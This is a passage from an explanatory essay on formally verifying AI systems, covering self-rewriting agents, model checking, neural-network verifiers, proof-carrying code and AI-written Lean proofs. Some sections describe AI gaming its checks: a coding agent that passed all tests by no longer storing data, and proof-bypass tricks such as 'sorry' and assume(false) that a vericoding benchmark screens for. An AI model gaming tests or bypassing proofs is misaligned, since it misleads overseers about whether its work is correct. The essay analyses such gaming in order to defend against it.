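He discusses similar designs. He accepts that the theorem does not apply if designers allow only a small, fixed set of changes, but says that this sacrifices some capacity for self-improvement. He also considers requiring a proof at each step, but objects that the system has to halt while it waits and that the new check has no general guarantee of correctness. However, the old version can keep working during the check, so only the improvement is delayed. No method guarantees that anyone will find a proof for a good rewrite, but if the checker accepts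 a proof from true axioms, the new version meets the specification.

People who trust the axioms can therefore conclude that no version will ever violate the specification. The axioms cannot prove this, because the proof would require the kind of general statement that Löb's theorem rules out. The gate works without that statement because it checks one actual proof at a time. If a version could install a new gate, it would first have to prove that the new gate would approve only safe versions, and the Löbian obstacle would return. Avoiding the obstacle means keeping the gate fixed, so that part of the system never improves.

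The gate also rejects good rewrites if nobody finds a proof for them. How often this happens depends on the specification. If the specification only restricts a predictor to a list of permitted actions, as in the earlier example, developers can retrain the predictor every day without a new proof. If the specification required good medical advice, the gate would be useless until somebody defined "good" exactly.

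General systems, not just narrow ones, can therefore stay certified, unless "general" means free to turn into anything at all. Obviously, nobody can guarantee that a system with that freedom will stay safe.

### Tests in place of proofs

*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) contrasts two kinds of self-improving system. The first, like the Gödel machine, searches for rewrites of itself that it can prove are improvements. Yampolskiy considered this approach infeasible in practice. The second has enough scientific skill to design and test its own replacement.

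Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a system that rewrites itself, described in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. They argue that nobody can prove in practice whether most changes to an AI system will help. For example, an extra testing tool may seem useful for a program that writes code but may confuse a model trained for a different set-up. Their system therefore judges changes by scores on programming benchmarks instead of requiring a proof.

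It starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and the ordinary code that gives the model its instructions and tools. The first agent has only a tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. Each round then works as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. Agents with high scores and few descendants have a better chance, but every agent has some chance.
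2. The parent analyses the records of its own benchmark attempts, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its own code.
3. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks, starting with a small set of 10.
4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the system discards it.

Keeping weaker agents in the archive matters because a change that brings no benefit now may make a later improvement possible. Over 80 rounds, the score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a collection of tasks in several programming languages. The changes included better editing tools and a way for agents to review proposed solutions. Results were worse in versions of the experiment without the archive and in versions where the agent making the changes never improved.

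These gains come from rewriting only part of the system. The language model's parameters stayed the same, and the agents could not change the procedure that selected and tested them. Zhang and colleagues chose SWE-bench Verified because they believed all its tasks were solvable, but OpenAI's later audit found many of them faulty. Choosing agents by their scores can also favour those that suit a particular benchmark, although the researchers report that the new features also helped with other models, benchmarks and tasks.

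A rising score is no evidence that a safety property survives each rewrite. Gumbau Mezquita describes a sequence of versions in which version t answers correctly for numbers up to t and incorrectly for all larger numbers. If testers check version t only on numbers up to t, every version passes despite being faulty. He does not claim that this is likely to happen by accident, but he does claim that every workable verifier has the same limitation, because it can examine only finitely many cases. This is true of testing, but a proof can cover infinitely many cases.

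Later systems still use benchmarks but search differently. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges agents by how productive their whole line of descendants is, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a task.

Repeated testing also creates a statistical problem. If a useless change has a 5% chance of passing by luck, about five out of a hundred useless changes will pass. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) proposes a gate that accepts a change only with a statistical certificate and keeps the total chance of error across all changes within a fixed limit. One way to keep the total to 5% would be to allow an error rate of 2.5% for the first change, 1.25% for the second, and so on. The system changes only a small add-on and the software around a model whose parameters stay fixed.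 Its certificates limit the risk of error but don't eliminate it, as a valid proof from true axioms would for the stated property.

Designers can use different methods to check usefulness and safety. A system could accept a rewrite only if tests suggest that it helps and a proof shows that it respects an exact limit on behaviour. The Darwin Gödel Machine already had a fixed procedure, outside the agents' control, that could enforce such a rule, but it checked only whether new agents worked and how well they scored.

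## Does it help that real computers and neural networks are finite?

The proof that halting is undecidable assumes that programs can use as much memory as they need. Every real computer has a fixed amount, so a simple procedure can determine whether it halts. That procedure can take far longer than the universe has existed, so the main obstacle for finite systems is computing time.

### Run it until it repeats

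Suppose a machine has a fixed amount of memory and receives nothing from outside. Its state is everything that determines what it does next, including the program, the data and the point it has reached in the program. If all this takes M bits, the machine has at most 2^M possible states. Within 2^M steps it must therefore either halt or return to an earlier state, in which case it will repeat the same steps forever.

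A machine with 3 bits has eight states, which we can number from 0 to 7. Suppose that at each step it squares its number, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 8, and that it halts if it reaches 7. Starting from 0, it goes to 1, 2, 5 and then 2 again, so it never halts. We can use the same run to answer other questions, such as whether the machine ever reaches 6. If the machine also receives input, one state can lead to several others, but there are still only eight states to explore.

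This doesn't contradict the halting theorem. The checker must store the machine's state and a counter that goes up to 2^M, which together take a little more than 2M bits. The program `contrary` contains the checker, so it needs more than M bits and is not one of the machines this checker is built for.

A machine with one kilobyte of memory has 2^8192, or about 10^2466, states. At 10^18 steps a second, checking them all would take more than 10^2440 years. The question is decidable because the number of states is finite, but checking every state is intractable.

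### Checking many states at once

Model checking automatically verifies finite machines, for example by showing that no sequence of inputs leads to a forbidden state. Simple model checkers list the states one by one. Symbolic model checkers describe whole sets of states with formulas, so the work depends on the size of the formulas instead of the number of states.

Take a counter that fills a kilobyte of memory, starts at 0 and adds 2 at each step, returning to 0 when it runs out of room. To prove that it never holds an odd number, a symbolic model checker can work backwards:

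1. The forbidden states are those in which the last bit is 1. This short formula covers 2^8191 states.
2. The checker calculates which states lead to a forbidden state in one step. Adding 2 never changes the last bit, so these are again the states in which the last bit is 1.
3. The set has stopped growing, so it contains every state from which the counter could ever become odd.
4. The starting state, 0, is not in the set, so the counter never becomes odd.

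Working forwards from 0 and adding one new state at a time would take 2^8191 steps.

Early symbolic model checkers stored their formulas as binary decision diagrams, which test one bit at a time and merge identical parts. In 1990, Jerry Burch, Edmund Clarke and colleagues used these diagrams to check a circuit design with more than 10^20 states. The diagrams stay small only if the set of states has a regular structure. Randal Bryant proved in 1991 that every such diagram for the middle bit of a product of two numbers grows exponentially with the length of the numbers.

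No known method avoids such growth in every case. Deciding whether a machine with a compact description can reach a forbidden state is PSPACE-complete, like the problem Statman studied, so checking the hardest machines of each size probably takes an impractical amount of time. The counter is not one of the hardest machines, and engineers design circuits to have a regular structure, partly so that people can understand them.

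### Systems that always stop

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) propose building AI systems that always halt. They assume that somebody has already written a judge, a program that decides whether an output is acceptable for a given input. They call a system aligned if the judge accepts its output for every input.

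An ordinary neural network always halts. If its inputs are L bits long, a program can run the network on all 2^L of them and pass each output to the judge. Melo and colleagues conclude that alignment is then decidable, though intractable. For example, a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, with three bytes per pixel, takes 24,576 bits, so the program would have to run the network on about 10^7398 images.

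Running a neural network in a loop can remove the guarantee that it will stop. A language model produces its answer piece by piece until it generates an end marker, and nothing ensures that it ever will, so developers stop it after a fixed number of pieces. An agent calls the model repeatedly, so it needs its own limit. Some reasoning methods deliberately make the model run longer by replacing its stop signal with the word "Wait". Melo and colleagues suggest a global step counter, or a hidden counter that eventually forces the model into a final state it can't leave, whatever the input.

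They also suggest a reward that falls over time, until continuing loses more reward than any result could add. They describe this as a mathematical guarantee of halting, but it is weaker than a counter outside the system's control, which stops the system regardless of what it does. An imperfect system may keep running despite the penalty.

Melo and colleagues' claim that a system whose halting is decidable also has decidable alignment needs a further assumption. The earlier program does something terrible if M stops within as many steps as the input has characters. This program halts on every input, yet no method can determine for every M whether the program ever does the terrible thing. The question becomes decidable again if there is a fixed limit on either the length of the input or the number of steps. A limit on steps is enough because a program that runs for at most a million steps,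 for example, can read only a limited part of its input. The global counter provides such a limit, but a guarantee that every run ends does not.

Even with both limits, the check may be infeasible. Suppose a program reads a 128-bit number, scrambles it with a cryptographic hash function and misbehaves if the result equals one particular value. Each run takes less than a millionth of a second. No known practical method for finding out whether any input triggers the misbehaviour is much faster than trying every input, which would take about 10 trillion years at 10^18 inputs a second.

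Melo and colleagues suggest limiting a system to something like 2^80 steps, which a computer at the same speed would complete in two weeks. But that is the time for a single run, and checking every input multiplies it by the number of inputs. They say in one place that a time penalty makes checking alignment tractable, and elsewhere only that it makes checking possible. Their argument supports only the weaker claim. They also say that checking a finite computer takes a much larger one. However, checking whether a machine without input halts takes only slightly more than twice its memory, and the limiting resource is time.

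When a program halts, someone can examine its output before it has any effect. Melo and colleagues propose a filter that uses a judge to check each output and replaces any the judge rejects with a harmless one. This avoids checking all inputs in advance, but someone still has to write the judge, which they consider the main difficulty.

### Does Trakhtenbrot's theorem close this way out?

Gumbau Mezquita objects that restricting AI to finite machines only moves the undecidability elsewhere. He relies on a theorem about finite structures that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950. A structure is a collection of objects with relations between them, such as cities joined by roads. First-order logic can describe structures with sentences such as "every city has a road to another city". Trakhtenbrot proved that no program can determine, for every first-order sentence, whether it is true in all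 finite structures.

The proof uses the halting problem again:

1. For any program M, write a sentence that describes a complete record of a run that halts. The record is a grid with a row for each moment and a column for each memory cell. The sentence requires the top row to be M's starting situation, each later row to follow from the one above by M's rules, and some row to show M halting.
2. If M halts, the record of its run is a finite structure that fits the sentence. If M never halts, no finite structure fits it.
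3. The opposite of the sentence is therefore true in all finite structures if and only if M never halts. A program that could always recognise such truths would solve the halting problem.

The theorem concerns infinitely many structures, with no limit on their size. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that any property of one fixed finite structure can be decided by exhaustive search. He argues that this is not enough for AI, because a guarantee must hold in whatever finite configuration the system produces next by modifying itself.

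But a computer stores its program in memory, so when the program rewrites itself, the machine moves to another of its 2^M states. A search through the states of a one-kilobyte machine therefore covers every rewrite the machine could make. If the system can acquire more memory up to some limit, the search has to cover the larger machine, which is still finite. Trakhtenbrot's theorem becomes relevant only if the system can grow without limit, and it is then no longer the fixed machine that Melo and colleagues had in mind.

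Even for systems without a size limit, the theorem rules out only a method that works for every sentence. Some sentences are easy to prove for all sizes at once. For example, the argument about the counter doesn't depend on its memory being a kilobyte, so it proves that a counter of any size that starts at 0 and adds 2 never becomes odd.

Gumbau Mezquita has a better objection in the cost of checking even one finite system, though he overstates it. His paper is a preprint by a single author, and although Trakhtenbrot's theorem is standard, several of his other statements about logic and complexity are wrong:

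- He writes that first-order logic is too weak to contain Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers. Peano arithmetic is itself a set of first-order axioms. These axioms also fit some structures other than the whole numbers, which may be what he means. Gödel's theorem applies to them regardless, so his conclusion about incompleteness survives.
- He claims that if P and PSPACE differ, some properties have no verification method faster than exponential. The assumption only rules out methods whose running time is a fixed power of the size n. A running time such as n^(log n) grows faster than any fixed power but more slowly than an exponential.
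- He equates second-order logic with the class NP. Fagin's theorem says this only of its existential part, in which a sentence may begin by stating that certain relations exist but may not make claims about all relations.
- He says that finding an efficient method for chess on the normal board is equivalent to settling whether P equals PSPACE. Such classes describe how difficulty grows with the size of the board, and the normal board has only one size.

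Chess still illustrates his practical point. The game is finite and every position has a correct evaluation, but he puts the number of positions on a normal board at about 10^44. Examining them all at 10^18 positions a second would take about 3 billion billion years.

### Why neural networks are hard to check

A typical property to verify for an image classifier is that no small change to a particular picture alters the answer. "Small" is defined exactly, for example as a change to each colour value of at most 1/255 of its range. The property doesn't cover other pictures, and people may care about different changes, but a verifier can use it as a specification.

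Many networks are built from ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and a constant, and returns the total if it is positive or 0 otherwise. For any fixed choice of which neurons are on (positive) and which are off, the whole network is a linear formula, and standard methods can quickly check whether any permitted input breaks the property. But a network with 300 neurons has up to 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, combinations of on and off.

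In the 2017 paper that introduced the verifier Reluplex, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that breaks a given property is NP-complete. Running the network is enough to check a particular input. Finding one that breaks the property is hard because a network can encode the kind of true-or-false logic puzzle that Guerzhoy mentioned.

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe test networks of this kind. One way to build such a network uses 1 for true and 0 for false:

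1. For the condition "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", add a neuron that calculates ReLU(y − x − z). It returns 1 if y is true and the other two are false, which is the only combination that breaks the condition. Otherwise it returns 0.
2. For each variable, add two neurons that calculate ReLU(x) and ReLU(2x − 1), and subtract the second from the first. For inputs between 0 and 1, the result is 0 only if x is exactly 0 or 1. This rules out answers such as "half true".
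3. Add up the results of step 1 in one output and those of step 2 in another. The puzzle has a solution if and only if some input makes both outputs 0.

A ReLU network with only 700 neurons can encode a puzzle with 100 variables and 500 conditions. A fast method for verifying every ReLU network would solve every puzzle of this kind quickly, so probably no such method exists. But nobody trains networks to encode hard puzzles, so the theorem does not determine how hard a particular trained network is to check.

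### Bounds instead of individual inputs

Verifiers avoid trying individual inputs by calculating limits for whole ranges. The simplest method is interval bound propagation, which works out the lowest and highest value that each neuron could have. Take a network with one input x and two neurons:

a = ReLU(x + 1)
b = ReLU(x)
y = a − b + 0.5

Suppose the network classifies an image as a cat if y is positive, and the original image has x = 0. If x may change by up to 0.4 in either direction, then a lies between 0.6 and 1.4, and b lies between 0 and 0.4. The lowest possible y is 0.6 − 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.7, so these few sums show that the answer is "cat" for all of the infinitely many values of x in that range.

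If x may change by up to 1, the method fails. a then lies between 0 and 2, and b between 0 and 1, so the lower limit for y is 0 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5, but y never actually falls below 0.5. The limit is too low because it combines a = 0, which requires x = −1, with b = 1, which requires x = 1. Java's compiler made the same kind of mistake when it treated two related conditions as independent.

Splitting the range solves the problem:

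| Range of x | Range of a | Range of b | Limits for y |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | −0.5 to 2.5 |
| −1 to 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 to 2.5 |

The lower limit is positive in both halves, which completes the proof. Verifiers that use this method, called branch and bound, split any piece they cannot settle, and in the worst case the number of pieces grows exponentially.

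Better bounds reduce the number of splits. When x is between −1 and 1, b is at most (x + 1)/2, and a is exactly x + 1. So y is at least (x + 1) − (x + 1)/2 + 0.5, which simplifies to x/2 + 1 and is never below 0.5. The verifier can prove the property without splitting because it keeps track of how each neuron depends on x. Choosing good splits also helps. Davis (2026) reports consistent speed-ups in two verifiers from trying out splits before committing to one.

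### What verifiers can handle

In VNN-COMP, an annual competition, verifiers receive networks, exact properties and a time limit for each question. A verifier has to prove the property or find an input that breaks it. These are some of the tests from 2025, which Kaulen and colleagues describe:

| Test | Parameters | Property | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | 4,000 | Every point in a region that represents similar sentences gets the same label | 20 seconds |
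| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Collision-avoidance advice meets a stated condition across a range of flight situations | 116 seconds |
| ViT | 68,000 to 76,000 | Small changes to an image don't alter its label | 100 seconds |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Small changes to an image don't alter its label | 480 seconds |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Small changes to an image don't alter its label | 100 seconds |

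The VNN-COMP winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 questions in the main part of the competition, proving 1,493 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,082. It combines branch and bound with limits like x/2 + 1 and runs on graphics processors.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The largest network in the competition, an image classifier called VGGNet-16, has 138 million. Some of the questions about it allow changes to only one pixel, while others allow changes to all 150,528 numbers in the image, so its inclusion doesn't show that a verifier can answer all of them. The ACAS Xu networks are much smaller than the traffic-sign classifiers, but the original questions about them took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished.

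Verifiers also make mistakes. Under the stricter of two scoring methods, the organisers counted 55 wrong results or missing counterexamples for SobolBox, five for NeuralSAT and two for CORA. SobolBox relies on sampling, so its makers do not claim it is sound. The winner had no such errors, but most of the questions have no independently known answer. One of the tests therefore consists entirely of false properties with well-hidden counterexamples, so any claimed proof probably means the verifier has a bug.

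The organisers also found counterexamples that worked on one computer but not on another, because the two rounded numbers differently. A real network computes with rounded numbers, so a proof that assumes exact arithmetic may not cover what the network does.

Each of these questions concerns a single output. Sasaki (2026) describes another competition, which covers networks that control a moving system, so each output affects the next input.

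### Transformers and language models

Large language models are transformers, a kind of network that repeatedly calculates how much each part of the input should influence the others. This involves multiplying quantities that both depend on the input, so a transformer, unlike a ReLU network, can't be broken down into linear pieces. Verifiers can still calculate bounds, but tight bounds are harder to get.

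Whether verification is decidable depends on how the transformer is defined. Jorge Pérez, Javier Marinković and Pablo Barceló showed in 2019 that a transformer can simulate any Turing machine if it calculates with unlimited precision and can generate output without limit. Whether such a transformer ever produces a particular word is therefore undecidable.

In 2024, Marco Sälzer, Eric Alsmann and Martin Lange studied transformers that read a text of any length and return only yes or no. They found that even though the output is so limited, no program can determine for every such transformer with idealised arithmetic whether some text produces a "yes". The reason is similar to the one behind Trakhtenbrot's theorem. The text can encode a complete record of another program's run, and the transformer can check that record.

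If numbers have a fixed number of digits, the question becomes decidable, even for texts of any length. But Sälzer and colleagues also showed that some versions are NEXPTIME-hard, meaning they are at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a program can check in exponential time. Mathematicians have proved that no polynomial-time method solves every case of such a problem.

Language models in use compute with a fixed number of digits and have a limit on the length of their input, so every question about a single output is decidable. A model that accepts up to 100,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10^500,000 possible inputs of the full length, so any practical proof has to cover nearly all of them without testing each one.

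The two transformers in the ViT test are tiny. Kimi K2, a language model that Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, 13 million times as many as the larger of them. The test transformers have two or three layers, and their designers simplified one of the standard components to make verification easier. They classify only about 60% of unaltered images correctly. The test's designers deliberately made it difficult by leaving out images for which a simple method already gave a proof. Even so, these results give no reason to think that a verifier could prove a comparable property of a whole modern language model.

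The safeNLP test involves verifying only a small part of a language-processing system. One of its two networks recognises when somebody asks a chatbot whether it is a robot. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, which a network with 128 hidden neurons classifies. For each question, the designers generated variations, such as rewordings and spelling mistakes, treated each variation's numbers as a point, and drew the smallest box containing all the points. The verifier must prove that the network classifies every point in the box correctly. A successful proof covers infinitely many points, but it doesn't cover the language model, and a new way of asking the question may fall outside the box.

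## Can the answers be checked instead of the system?

Nobody can yet prove much about a whole language model, but users don't always need such a proof. They can instead accept only answers that come with evidence a small, trusted program can check. If the check is sound, the accepted answers are correct no matter how the model found them or how often it gets others wrong.

### Finding and checking

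In 1903, the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2^67 − 1, or 147,573,952,589,676,412,927, equals 193,707,721 times 761,838,257,287. By a well-known account, finding the factors took him "three years of Sundays", but checking them takes only one multiplication.

Computer scientists call evidence of this kind a certificate. A certificate can also show that nothing better exists. Suppose a model answers that 97 is the largest whole number that divides both 8,051 and 8,633. Two divisions confirm that 97 divides them, but a larger number might too. The model can rule this out by adding one line:

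14 × 8,633 − 15 × 8,051 = 97.

Any number that divides both 8,633 and 8,051 also divides the left side, so it divides 97 and can't be larger than 97. The checker needs only a little arithmetic and no search.

Levin search relies on the same kind of check, but it gets its candidates by going through all programs. A trained model can propose the candidates instead. The guarantee stays the same because it comes from the check, and the model's knowledge may make nearly all of the search unnecessary. Unlike Levin search, though, the model may never find an answer even when one exists.

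### Programs that come with proofs

Checking one answer does not show whether the next is right. If a model writes a program that thousands of people will run on their own data, it is better to check once that the program is right for every input, with a proof as the certificate.

George Necula and Peter Lee described such an arrangement, proof-carrying code, in 1996. Their example was an operating system that lets users install small programs to filter network traffic. A faulty or malicious filter could damage the whole system, so the installation works as follows:

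1. The operating system publishes a safety policy. It might state, for example, that a filter may write only to its own small area of memory.
2. The author sends the filter together with a proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The operating system works out from the filter's code which statement must be true for the filter to be safe, and checks that the proof establishes exactly that statement.
4. If the proof is valid, the filter runs at full speed with no further monitoring.

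Step 3 prevents the author from attaching a proof about some other program. If someone alters the filter on the way, the system rejects it unless the proof still fits, in which case the altered filter is also safe. Necula and Lee reported that checking took 1 to 3 milliseconds.

Proof assistants do this for mathematical statements in general. Their small trusted program, the kernel, contains only the axioms and a few rules for getting from one line to the next. A proof might include these lines:

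1. Every multiple of 4 is even.
2. 8,052 is a multiple of 4, because 4 × 2,013 = 8,052.
3. 8,052 is even.

The kernel confirms that line 1 has its own proof, that the multiplication in line 2 is right, and that line 3 follows from substituting 8,052 into line 1. A proof of a large theorem has millions of such steps, but none is harder to check. The software that searches for proofs can be full of bugs, because the kernel still checks everything it produces.

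*AlgoVeri* (2026) describes two kinds of tools for verified programs. In Lean, the user writes commands that guide the construction of a proof. In Dafny and in Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust, the user adds invariants and other hints to the code, and an automatic solver completes the proof. The second approach usually takes less writing, but the solver is far larger than Lean's kernel, and anyone who relies on Dafny has to trust the solver.

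### Why Rice's theorem does not rule this out

Rice's theorem rules out a checker that receives only a program and always determines correctly whether the program meets its specification. A proof checker also receives a proof, which has finitely many lines, and only has to check each line against a fixed set of rules and the lines before it. Whoever writes the proof has to search for it, and that search might never end.

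However, the checker rejects any correct program that comes without a proof. Today it would have to reject Pérez-Acle's Goldbach program, even if the program is harmless.

Each program that passes has a checked proof, which provides the guarantee that language models' code lacks, according to the column in Communications of the ACM. But a model may still fail to produce such a program, so the column's point about the hardest specifications still holds.

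### The vericoding benchmark

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models can write a program and its proof together. The benchmark has 12,504 formal specifications (7,141 in Lean, 3,029 in Dafny and 2,334 in Verus). The experiments used only those that passed quality checks.

One task is to add two binary numbers stored as lists of 0s and 1s. The specification requires the result to be a list of 0s and 1s whose value equals the sum of the two input values. The model has to write the code and prove that this holds for all valid inputs. If the verifier rejects the attempt, the model receives the error messages and tries again, up to five times for most tasks. It may change the code to make the proof easier, but it can't change the specification.

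A separate script looks for code that bypasses the proof. In Lean, for example, the word `sorry` marks a gap to fill later, and in Dafny and Verus, `assume(false)` introduces a false assumption from which anything follows. The researchers also prepared for models to open a comment in one block of code and close it in another, which would make the specification in between disappear, but no model tried this.

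| Language | Tasks solved by the best single model | Tasks solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

Combining the successes of nine models would be misleading on an ordinary benchmark, because a user wouldn't know which model's answer to trust. Here the verifier identifies the successful attempt, so anyone who can afford to run all nine models gets the results in the right-hand column.

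Models usually wrote the code without trouble but failed on the proof. Bursuc and colleagues think Verus was harder than Dafny partly because Verus uses the computer's own number types, so a proof also has to show that no number becomes too large to store. They suggest that models did worst in Lean because their Lean training was mostly in mathematics rather than in verifying code.

The researchers also read a sample of the successful solutions. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poorly translated from a different language. So almost a quarter of the solutions they read were valid proofs of something other than what the original author meant.

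These results are a year old, and most of the tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code. On an older set of Dafny programs that lack only verifier hints, the best single-model score had already risen from 68% in June 2024 to 89%. Newer benchmarks come closer to real projects. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) uses one, Dalek Bench, in which models complete and repair Lean proofs inside an existing code repository.

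### Verified software in 2026

By October 2026, AI systems were writing proofs about widely used software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude wrote formal proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, working from their compiled code. The work, done with the formal methods company Theorem, also uncovered bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The total reported in Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) works out at about 1.5 million lines per library.

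No person could read all that, but a program checks the proofs, so people need to read only the statements they establish, which are much shorter. Anthropic is reporting on its own model, but this kind of result requires less trust than a benchmark score because anyone who has the proofs can rerun the checker. The statements are also narrower than seL4's specification, so a library can have every security property on the list and still calculate the wrong answer.

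A team at Google DeepMind went further with one piece of software, the library that handles encryption in the messaging app Signal. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* describes how people and agents based on the model Gemini 4 Carbon did it:

1. The agents defined in Lean what each processor instruction does and how memory and the operating system behave.
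2. The team and the agents wrote specifications for the library's cryptography, along with about 1.2 million lines of Lean on the mathematics behind it.
3. The agents wrote another 5.3 million lines to show that the compiled program matches the specifications, and flagged 1% of the codebase for people to review.

The article concludes that Signal is safe, which goes too far. The proof covers the cryptographic engine in one compiled library, and the rest of the app and the phone could still have faults. The proof also depends on the definitions from step 1, most of which came from the same agents. If a definition gives the wrong result for some instruction, the real program may fail even if the proof is valid.

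*Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) discusses lean-zip, a smaller project that compresses files. Lean has checked a proof that compressing any data and then decompressing it returns exactly the original. The proof doesn't show that lean-zip makes files smaller, because a program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy the theorem.

Lorica also describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, yet passed all the tests. Requiring a theorem like lean-zip's, that whatever goes in can come out again, would have stopped it. With such a theorem in place, developers can let an agent try drastic optimisations, because the checker rejects any that lose data. This is why Lorica thinks proofs could speed up AI programming as well as make it more reliable.

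### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Mathematics suits this method better than software, because mathematical statements are already nearly exact. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI warned that results without a Lean proof could contain errors.

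Fewer than half of the main results in the 700 AI mathematical works OpenAI published have Lean proofs. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports about 42%, and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports about a third.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts one day after the release. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others. None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof, as thezvi notes in *New Math from OpenAI*. We would expect this if Lean catches such errors, but it is weak evidence because a single mistake led to all three withdrawals. Most of the results had no Lean proof, so a random mistake would probably have been in one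 of those anyway.

The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be right or fixable, but he also expects errors, possibly serious ones, in some of the proofs that Lean has not checked. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean expert, read 30 manuscripts in his field. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he found only seven relevant, and only one with a Lean proof. Lean's kernel can confirm that a theorem follows from the axioms, but people still have to decide whether the theorem matters.

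Formal proofs are becoming faster to write. OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to produce its claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids, and formalising and checking it took another 17, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. In September, Anthropic took 11 days to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in about 13 million lines. By November, its researchers could do it in 30 hours, according to Quanta Magazine.

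The same tools can check work by people. Yampolskiy cites an estimate that at least a third of mathematical publications contain errors. When the company Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof spans tens of thousands of pages, it found 96 errors, all minor, in 47 published papers.

### A checker that asks random questions

Some proofs are too long for even a computer to check easily. Yampolskiy mentions one that takes up 200 terabytes. An interactive proof avoids writing everything down. A weak checker sends random questions to a powerful but untrusted prover, and the answers would almost certainly expose a false claim.

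Take the formula g(x, y) = 3xy + 2x + y. The prover claims that adding up its values for all four combinations of x and y, where each is 0 or 1, gives 9. The checker could simply add four numbers, but with 100 variables there would be 2^100 of them. The following method also works then:

1. The prover sends a formula for the total at any fixed x, that is, for g(x, 0) + g(x, 1). The right formula is 7x + 1.
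2. The checker tries x = 0 and x = 1. The results are 1 and 8, which add up to 9, as claimed.
3. The checker picks a random x from a range of a million numbers, say 5. The prover's formula gives 36, so g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) should be 36 too.
4. The checker calculates g(5, 0) = 10 and g(5, 1) = 26. The sum is 36, so it accepts the claim.

Suppose the prover had claimed a total of 10. To pass step 2, it would have needed a wrong formula, such as 8x + 1. The graphs of two different formulas of this kind are straight lines that meet at most once, so the wrong formula gives the right value for at most one x. At x = 5, for example, it gives 41 instead of 36. The prover has to send its formula before it learns which x the checker will pick, so the false claim has at most a one in a million chance of passing.

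With more variables, the checker repeats the first three steps for the next variable instead of calculating the sum in step 4. Each round removes one variable, so 100 variables require 100 rounds and one calculation of g at the end. In practice, the checker works with remainders after division by a large prime, which keeps the numbers short.

Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan discovered this method around 1990, and Adi Shamir soon extended it to every problem in PSPACE. One of those problems is whether a machine with a compact description can ever reach a forbidden state. So a powerful enough prover could convince somebody with an ordinary computer that a finite machine is safe, even if the machine has far too many states to list. The prover would still have to do the hard computation. The checker also has a tiny chance of accepting a false claim, so it is not sound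 in the strict sense.

### Models trained to prove their own answers

A model that is right 99% of the time can still be wrong on any particular answer. In 2024, Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proposed self-proving models, which are trained to prove to a verifier that each answer is right.

The experiment tested models on finding the largest number that divides two others, with inputs of up to 10,000. A small transformer had to give the answer and the two multipliers that prove it, such as 14 and −15 in the earlier example. An ordinary model of the same size got nearly all the answers right but proved none of them. After training on examples of accepted proofs, the model proved about 60% of its answers. Further training, which rewarded the model when the verifier accepted its proof, raised this to about 78%. A model trained instead on examples that included the intermediate steps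 proved about 96%.

The verifier rejects every wrong answer, whichever model produced it. Better training only reduces the number of right answers it rejects for lack of a proof. People have known a fast method for this problem since antiquity, so the experiment demonstrates the principle but has no practical use. In *Cyber Defence*, Metz describes how AI companies apply the same principle on a much larger scale when they train models by trial and error to write Lean proofs.

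### What people still have to trust

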